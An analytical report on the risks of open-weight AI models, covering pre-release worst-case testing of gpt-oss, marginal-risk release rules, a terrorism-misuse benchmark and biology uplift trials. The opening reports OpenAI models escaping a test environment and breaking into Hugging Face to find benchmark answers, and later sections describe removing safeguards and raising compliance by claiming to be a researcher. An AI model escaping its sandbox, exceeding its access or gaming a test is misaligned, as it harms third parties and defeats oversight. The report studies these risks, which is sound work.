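Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent the attack, which began inside the company that controlled them. But nobody intended the attack, so it provides little evidence about how much open-weight or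 closed models add to deliberate misuse.

Press accounts gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits it with containing the attack, and Fortune (2026) says Hugging Face also used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only in describing its analysis of the log. An AI-assisted monitoring system raised the first alarm, and staff removed the intruder by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI says Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction" with open models, so these models may have helped more directly, but neither company describes how.

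The incident is good evidence that defenders can need a model that won't refuse them and that they can run privately. It does not show that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis than the commercial models, because their safeguards blocked the analysis. Hugging Face is also not a typical victim. It already had powerful computers and specialist staff, and its business depends on open models, although it said explicitly that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted ones. Many companies would have had to prepare in advance, as Boudier (2026) advises in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to setting up an open model for defence.

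Vetting security teams could solve part of the problem without publishing any weights. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defensive work. That may prevent another refusal, but a team using a hosted model would still have to send its attack data and any exposed credentials to an outside company during an emergency.

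## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the worst-case test before release

Evidence from real attacks comes too late to stop a release, so a developer that wants to know how dangerous an open-weight model could become has to test it before release. In 2025 OpenAI did this by trying to make its own model, gpt-oss-120b, dangerous. It published the model on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b.

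Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of the test, points out that such figures describe only the released version. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing and then teach it more about the harmful task.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach what the company calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

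### How OpenAI adapted the model

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They described their methods only in outline and kept the adapted models private.

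They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so if the adapted gpt-oss scored below o3, it was probably below that level too.

### Results in biology

The team's main biology tests consisted of written questions, and it compared the models' scores with those of scientists.

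| Test | Expert score | Did adapted gpt-oss reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | No | About equal | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | No | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | No | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Yes | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |

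The adapted gpt-oss and o3 were effectively tied in the first row, though the sources differ slightly on which was ahead. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead, the model card has o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the adapted gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add only a little to what open models could do in biology. Without adaptation or browsing, gpt-oss did about as well as at least one existing open model on most tests.

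Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, not from the specialist training, so an attacker could have achieved much of it without OpenAI's biology data.

### Results in hacking

Specialist training helped even less with hacking. On professional-level challenges, the adapted model scored three percentage points below o3, and its small improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of the software for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

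The team also used five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was far from being able to attack a company on its own, but because every model scored zero, the results cannot show which is more dangerous.

The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These general weaknesses also make a model worse at ordinary programming, so developers were already working on them. Later open models were therefore likely to get better at hacking even if nobody trained them for it.

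OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither adapted version had reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's team was in some ways better equipped than this attacker, because it used the company's own system for training reasoning models and had some biology data that would have been hard for a novice to assemble.

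In other ways the team may have done less than a determined attacker would. It used a fairly small training dataset and simple tools, and it did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do, so somebody else might make a more dangerous version than their "worst case".

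The assumption that the attacker could not build a comparable model also depends more on expertise than on money. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which an attacker with a budget of millions could afford. The attacker would still need the data and the skill to use it, and would have to pay for any failed attempts.

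The research organisation METR (2025), which reviewed the test for OpenAI, mentions a possibility that the test did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. Attackers could then download a more capable model without the start-up's money or skill.

Attackers also have more time than OpenAI had. The weights have not changed since August 2025, but training methods and the tools people connect to models have improved, so a test from that month cannot establish what someone could do with gpt-oss now.

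OpenAI did say which attackers it had in mind. Zhang finds that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, including skills, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

### From test scores to real harm

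OpenAI defines the High level by how much a model helps a novice, but the study included no novices. It tested the model on questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold up someone making a weapon. A person who gets a correct answer may still lack the materials or practical skill to use it. But a patient user might get more out of the model by asking follow-up questions than a fixed set of questions can show.

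How the models compare with experts also depends on which expert score is used. On the test of obscure practical knowledge, taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%, which no model matched. An expert who did better than four-fifths of the others scored 63%. Every model beat that score, and so outperformed most of the experts.

The decision to release gpt-oss relied heavily on the test of published lab procedures. METR notes that o3, which was close to the High level, had already passed the expert scores on the other three tests in an earlier set of four. Both gpt-oss and o3 fell well short of experts at finding errors in lab procedures, including on the new test that used unpublished ones. This is the study's best evidence that neither model could replace an experienced scientist, but it is a narrow basis for a release that OpenAI could not reverse.

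The scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre processor and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are much larger. Even if gpt-oss provided no more information than those models, it could have made that information available to more people.

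Harmless questions are also poorly suited to measuring what an attacker gains from an open model that answers dangerous questions, because a closed model will usually answer the harmless ones. One outside reviewer suggested calculating what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and switching to an open one whenever the closed one refused. OpenAI decided against this because closed models refused so few of the test questions that the result would not have been informative. That was a reasonable objection to running the calculation on those questions, but it left the risk of combined use unmeasured.

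Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the gpt-oss study, a high score would have been a strong reason to withhold the model, but the lower scores show only that one capable team failed to make the model more dangerous.

### The comparison models

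OpenAI at first compared the adapted gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss generally did better in SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing. OpenAI ran its own tests on them and concluded that they were advanced enough that gpt-oss was not a significant step forward.

Those two releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making gpt-oss itself any safer. A developer that relies only on such comparisons could hold back a model that fails one, wait for a competitor to publish a similar model, and then release its own unchanged.

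When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it did not adapt the others for biology or give them the same tools. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This made the comparison cautious about added risk, but the study did not establish how dangerous the existing open models could become.

The comparison with o3, by contrast, may have understated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. In biology, the team used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, as an upper estimate of how much help an attacker could get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. Most attackers would get less than that, so gpt-oss might have been a bigger improvement on o3 for them than the scores suggest.

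### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang advised OpenAI on the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on errors in lab procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures, so a model could not have seen the answers online.

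METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds internally before testing, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but it did not know how dangerous the model would have had to become for OpenAI to stop the release.

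In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. The claim is fair in that no reviewer could block the release, though the reviewers' advice did improve the test.

### Whether later releases had similar tests

Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. The companies may have tested them privately, but outsiders had no way to tell.

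Thinking Machines came closer to OpenAI's approach in 2026, when it tested versions of its Inkling models that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. Z.AI completed safety evaluations before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but Tse and colleagues do not mention in their account of the release whether Z.AI first tried to make the model more dangerous.

This unevenness affects careful developers too. If a company publishes a model without a worst-case test, the next developer may use that model as a baseline without knowing how much risk it added.

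### How small increases add up

The main objection to using marginal risk as a release rule is that each release can add little to the one before while the total keeps growing. Suppose, in an invented example, that developers publish ten open models in turn, and each raises the expected harm from open models by 3%. If defences do not improve in the meantime, the total after *n* releases is:

risk after *n* releases = starting risk × 1.03ⁿ

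If each release is 3% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases is 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 times the starting risk, and after 24 releases it has doubled. A rule that allowed any model less than 5% riskier than the last would approve all of these releases.

Tse and colleagues cite a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable by itself. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommended that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable and then measure marginal risk against that fixed level.

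Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method. They say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach High capability without a clear jump in any single release.

A developer can reply that withholding its own model would change little if others kept releasing theirs. Suppose the fifth developer in the example holds back while the others publish as planned. Total risk will be about 3% lower until the sixth model comes out, and after the tenth it will still be 34% above the starting level. The fifth developer will have given up its users and income, and delayed the increase only briefly.

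This reply is strong when competitors are about to release something equivalent. But every developer in the sequence can use it, so it could justify all ten releases, including those that happened only because each company expected the next one to go ahead. A delay can also be useful if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for an attack. And companies sometimes withhold weights, as Meta did when it launched Muse Spark in 2026.

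### Fixed thresholds and moving baselines

A fixed threshold would stop the sequence if everyone followed it. If developers in the example agreed not to let total risk rise more than 20% above its starting level, the first six releases would raise it by 19% and the seventh would have to wait. If only one developer followed the threshold, the others could still raise total risk by 34%.

Fixed thresholds are harder to apply than this suggests, because nobody can measure total risk that precisely. OpenAI's High level is a threshold for capability, which developers can test, but the same capability may become less dangerous as defences improve. A threshold may also be too strict if an equally capable and convenient model is already free to download, because keeping another one private deprives honest users of it without doing much to stop attackers.

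A moving baseline avoids that problem and is easier to test, since a developer can ask two models the same questions. But the standard falls whenever another company releases a riskier model.

OpenAI used both methods for gpt-oss, which had to stay below the High level and add little to existing open models. Using both is better than relying on either alone, because the fixed threshold limits how far a series of releases that each add a little can go. But OpenAI kept its exact thresholds private, so outsiders cannot check whether they stay fixed from one release to the next. METR suggests that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged for each new model, or at least share any updates before testing begins.

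*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers, with access depending on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. Under such a rule, a developer could not justify publishing an open model solely because a similar one already exists.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It combines marginal risk with release thresholds and covers open-weight models that approach or match the most advanced models' abilities in risky fields.

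The framework treats worst-case testing as a necessary step and cites OpenAI's study as an example. It recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through further training. It also accounts for the fact that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can run.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, to make up for the controls a developer loses on release. By that reasoning, showing that gpt-oss was slightly less capable than o3 would not be enough, because a level of ability acceptable in a hosted model might be too high in one that anyone could download and alter.

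The framework sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go straight to open release if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after its safeguards are removed. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer should suspend its release and re-evaluate it. Tse and colleagues take the red lines from a companion framework. They would set the margin of safety by weighing how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope.

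Marginal risk helps determine how much scrutiny a release needs. Models more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Models at the same level need standardised tests, and models well below it need only simpler checks.

A weakness of this part of the framework is that its baseline moves. As closed models improve, an open model can become more dangerous and still get the lightest checks. The red lines should prevent the worst outcome, but simplified checks might not reveal that a model had crossed one. Tse and colleagues recognise that risk can accumulate and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically, but they do not set a numerical limit on total risk.

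The framework consists of recommendations, which Concordia AI has no power to enforce. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a practical example of the yellow-zone approach, but it came before the framework, so it is not evidence that Z.AI will accept a delay or a refusal when its own rules call for one.

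## Help with weapons and terrorism, and the claim to be a researcher

OpenAI's test measured what gpt-oss could do after experts had trained it to stop refusing. Most people who want to misuse a model won't train it. They will question whatever version they find, so how readily a model helps matters as well as its knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the first results of a benchmark that compares how readily models help terrorists. The organisation, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, paid for the pilot itself.

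### The pilot by Tech Against Terrorism

The team collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests, all in English, covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has catalogued. Each was a single question with no follow-up, and the team worded it in three ways. The user admitted wanting to cause harm in one version, gave no purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third.

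To judge whether an answer gave uplift, the team compared it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. The 2023 MIT study of pandemic pathogens did not make this comparison. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what a search would return. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so anyone who read only the opening lines would have counted these answers as safe.

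The models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives but only about a third of those involving knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. Developers seem to have concentrated on the threats that are easiest to recognise. Questions about knives are also harder to judge, because most people buy them for cooking.

Tech Against Terrorism calls these results a conservative floor, since a real user can rephrase a question and try again. But earlier messages in a conversation can also give a model more reason to refuse, and a test of single questions cannot detect those refusals. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude refused to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases. In one, it refused to answer a question about where to buy knives in Dublin because the user had already asked about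 revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school.

DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the overall share of usable answers at 32%. That figure depends partly on which models the team chose, and two of the 27 were versions that other people had altered to remove their safeguards. If each model received the same number of requests and every answer from the two altered models was usable, the share for the other 25 was about 27%.

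Each model's place in the ranking is based on only about 90 answers, so the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way. The grading is also hard to check, because whether an answer goes beyond a web search is partly subjective, and publishing the answers for others to grade would be dangerous. The pilot dealt only with text, and nobody tried to carry out what the models suggested.

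### Open, closed and stripped models

The pilot's safety ranking did not separate open models from closed ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral did worst among those with their safeguards intact. The pilot included only four closed models, too few for a general comparison, but Falcon3's result shows that a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests well and still publish its weights.

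This finding applies to models as their developers released them. The two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Other people had altered ordinary open-weight models to make them and shared them on mainstream hosting sites, so users did not need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. Someone who finds Falcon3 too cautious can look for an altered version or make one, whereas a Claude user has to get past safeguards that Anthropic can strengthen after each failure.

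A model that agrees to every request may still give wrong instructions, and removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities. In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the public could easily find. Nine produced material that the graders considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

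### A research exemption that nobody checks

When the user claimed to be a researcher instead of admitting a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The technical request stayed the same, so any dangerous information in the answer would have been just as dangerous. DW reported the 42% alongside the 32% of answers that were usable, which makes the effect of claiming to be a researcher look smaller than it was. The two figures measure different things, since a model can comply and still give a useless answer.

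The models were making an informal exception for research. Developers train them to help scientists and refuse attackers, but the stated purpose is often the only thing in a single message that distinguishes the two. Meta looked at applications before it sent anyone LLaMA, whereas a model that relies on the user's stated purpose has no application to check. A legal exemption for research also makes someone accountable for a false claim, which this informal exception does not.

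How much the claim should reassure a model depends on who makes it. In terms of probability:

odds of harmful intent after the claim = odds before × (share of wrongdoers who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that a user is a wrongdoer are 1 to 1,000 before they give a reason. If half of honest users say they are researchers and only 5% of wrongdoers do, the claim lowers the odds to 1 to 10,000. But anyone can make the claim. Once wrongdoers learn that it works and half of them make it too, the odds return to 1 to 1,000, and the claim no longer helps distinguish them from honest users.

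The exemption also serves honest researchers badly. The models still did not comply with 58% of the requests that stated a research purpose. Some of those refusals were surely right, because few researchers need working instructions for an attack. But a real expert with a good reason has no way to prove it in a chat window.

### Why public weights cannot have verified users

A company that hosts its model can check who is asking, as OpenAI does with the security teams in its trusted access programme. It can require evidence of an employer and a project, record what the customer does, and end access if the work changes.

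The same approach suits biology. A 2025 laboratory trial tested what models could teach beginners. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the usual safety filters, called classifiers, switched off. The companies presumably had to arrange this, because they run the classifiers on their own systems. The researchers got fewer restrictions for a defined purpose and kept the chat records, and nobody received a copy of an unrestricted model.

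Verification has weaknesses. An approved employee can misuse access or lose a password, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a well-known university. The company can correct such mistakes for individual customers.

A developer cannot reserve help for verified researchers when it releases weights publicly, because everyone downloads the same file. It could train the model to ask for proof of identity, but a user could remove that behaviour along with the other refusals. It could also send an unrestricted version only to approved laboratories, but their copies might leak, as LLaMA did. A more promising option is to publish a model trained on filtered data and keep a fuller version on the developer's own computers for verified users, though such filtering has not always worked.

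### Trials that measure people

The Tech Against Terrorism pilot assessed only text, and measuring uplift directly requires experiments with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word "uplift" causes confusion and recommends stating exactly which system, people, outcome and comparison a trial involved. Differences in these details explain most of the apparent disagreement between the biology trials.

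*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes early trials by OpenAI (100 participants) and RAND that found no significant gain over using the internet alone. Both trials used models that are now very old, and neither asked participants to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each person was in.

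Only four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, and people who had them got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data are consistent with either.

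The trial also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the model made no difference, though it does count against very large effects.

A second trial, which tested work done on a computer, had much more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13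 hours for some tasks.

| What the trial measured | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: score on virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: score on questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: score on a long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

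The main result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain, at roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

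Unlike in the other tests, models made no clear difference in the long design task, for which the team had given every participant the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' value elsewhere lay in finding and explaining the right literature. That helps a novice, but a knowledgeable friend or a good library could also provide it. The evidence from this task is weaker than from the others because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused.

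Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models had little difficulty with safeguards. They based this on comments that gave no sign of difficulty, but someone who met a refusal may not have mentioned it. The participants were answering test questions, so they did not have to persuade a model to help with an attack. The figure shows that safeguards rarely interrupted this work, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an open request for a weapon.

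### Why a useful answer may not become a skill

One plausible cause of the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or seeing when cells are unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the physical technique.

Novices also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In the laboratory trial, the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended unsuitable materials, errors an expert might have caught. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Even in the computer trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were either failing to get the models' best answers or overruling correct ones.

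A real attacker faces obstacles that neither trial included. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A terrorist would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, then make a usable weapon and deliver it.

For these reasons, a good score in biology is weaker evidence that a model would be of practical help, and the same is true of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss, which came from written questions. This reasoning does not apply to every kind of request, because a person needs no manual skill to use advice on how to avoid surveillance or where to buy a gun. The pilot found models especially willing to help with such requests.

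The laboratory result is also becoming out of date, because models have improved and people have gained experience using them since the trial ended in August 2025. The team cautions against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Because the classifiers were off, the trial may better indicate what a novice could get from an open-weight model of similar ability than what the public got from hosted services. But it did not test an open-weight model, and no trial described here directly compared one with a closed model whose safeguards were on. A developer would need that comparison to estimate the added risk of publishing weights.

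### AI in plots and armed groups

Terrorists already use chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI for operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links the cases, which involved at least 11 tools, to more than 70 deaths.

The count records links to AI, but it does not show that anyone died who would have lived without it. A chatbot may have supplied a crucial detail in one case and only a few sentences in another. DW reports, for instance, that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025. The true number of cases is probably higher, because they become public only when police recover the conversations and somebody discloses them.

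The number of known attacks and plots involving chatbots has grown. Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation once described the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who talked to a chatbot about killing Queen Elizabeth before his arrest at Windsor Castle in 2021, as the only one of its kind he knew of. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists several more from 2025, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a foiled plot in Singapore.

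The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the study. Former members of both main factions described special units that put commanders' questions to chatbots and passed the answers back. Foreign jihadists had trained some commanders to use the tools, and one session had roughly 30 to 50 people. The former members credited AI with stronger explosives and tactics that put fewer fighters at risk.

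Such accounts may exaggerate. Former fighters could not know how the group would have developed without AI, and the foreign trainers may also have taught them military skills. Juelich does not claim to have measured how much the group's abilities improved or to have found attacks that only AI made possible. The study is strong evidence that the group's use of AI was organised, but much weaker evidence of what effect that use had.

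The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and described managing paid subscriptions and switching accounts when a company blocked one. This suggests they used hosted services, including those of companies that also publish open weights. Refusals and bans hindered but did not stop them. Researchers told DW that extremists elsewhere have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

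### Faster work or new abilities

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that analysts overstate the danger. They say AI makes terrorists' propaganda and research more efficient, but there is little evidence that it gives them new ways to attack. Terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, built bombs around a Swiss pocket timer made to remind drivers about parking meters. Experts have warned for years about destructive cyberattacks by terrorists, but Glazzard and colleagues know of none that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist group.

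They published this in May 2026, two months before Juelich's study. Their description of terrorist use of AI as limited in scale now looks too cautious, since Boko Haram had apparently built it into the chain of command. Their distinction between efficiency and new ability holds up better, because the uses Juelich recorded were conventional. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

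AI can lead to more deaths by making attackers more efficient, even if it gives them no new abilities. If it raised the number of attempted attacks, their success rate and the damage from each success by 10% each, expected harm would rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI was unlikely to make attacks more successful but that many more attacks would involve it. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, put more weight on speed and on a chatbot's ability to coach someone through a plan. The trials partly support Hadley's argument, because novices with models got further even when they did not finish.

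The features that sceptics say terrorists like in a tool are also found in an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, which is free, adaptable and, on private hardware, hard to monitor. At present a hosted chatbot is usually easier to use and more capable than anything that runs on a cheap laptop, which may explain why Boko Haram paid for subscriptions. Better identity checks and bans on hosted services would make downloaded models more attractive to such groups. The current cases therefore give little idea of how much terrorists would use open weights if hosted services became harder to abuse.

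## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and cyberattack skill in a downloadable model

The most capable hacking models have so far been closed, so an attacker who wants the best one has to use a hosted service and get past its safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

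AISI calculates the lag by finding a leading closed model with about the same score as the open one and counting the months between their releases. This gives the lag on the day the open model comes out. The lag then grows by a month every month until a better open model appears.

### AISI's two kinds of test

The July estimate was based on tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two open models most likely to be the strongest at hacking. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five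 months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which test a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been among the best at hacking when it was released. Both open models were therefore further behind at combining skills than at using them individually. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost its way in a long task.

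The open models were much cheaper to run:

| Models compared | Range attempt using 100 million tokens | Each short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time, which excludes harder tasks where a cheap model might need many more attempts. Still, an attacker could make about 70 range attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

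AISI did not adapt the open models for hacking, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results may overstate how well the models would do against defended systems. AISI also warned that its estimate might not hold. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking it had recorded, and it did not know whether open models would repeat them as quickly.

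### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment, in which CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was the best open model yet but far behind the best American models.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

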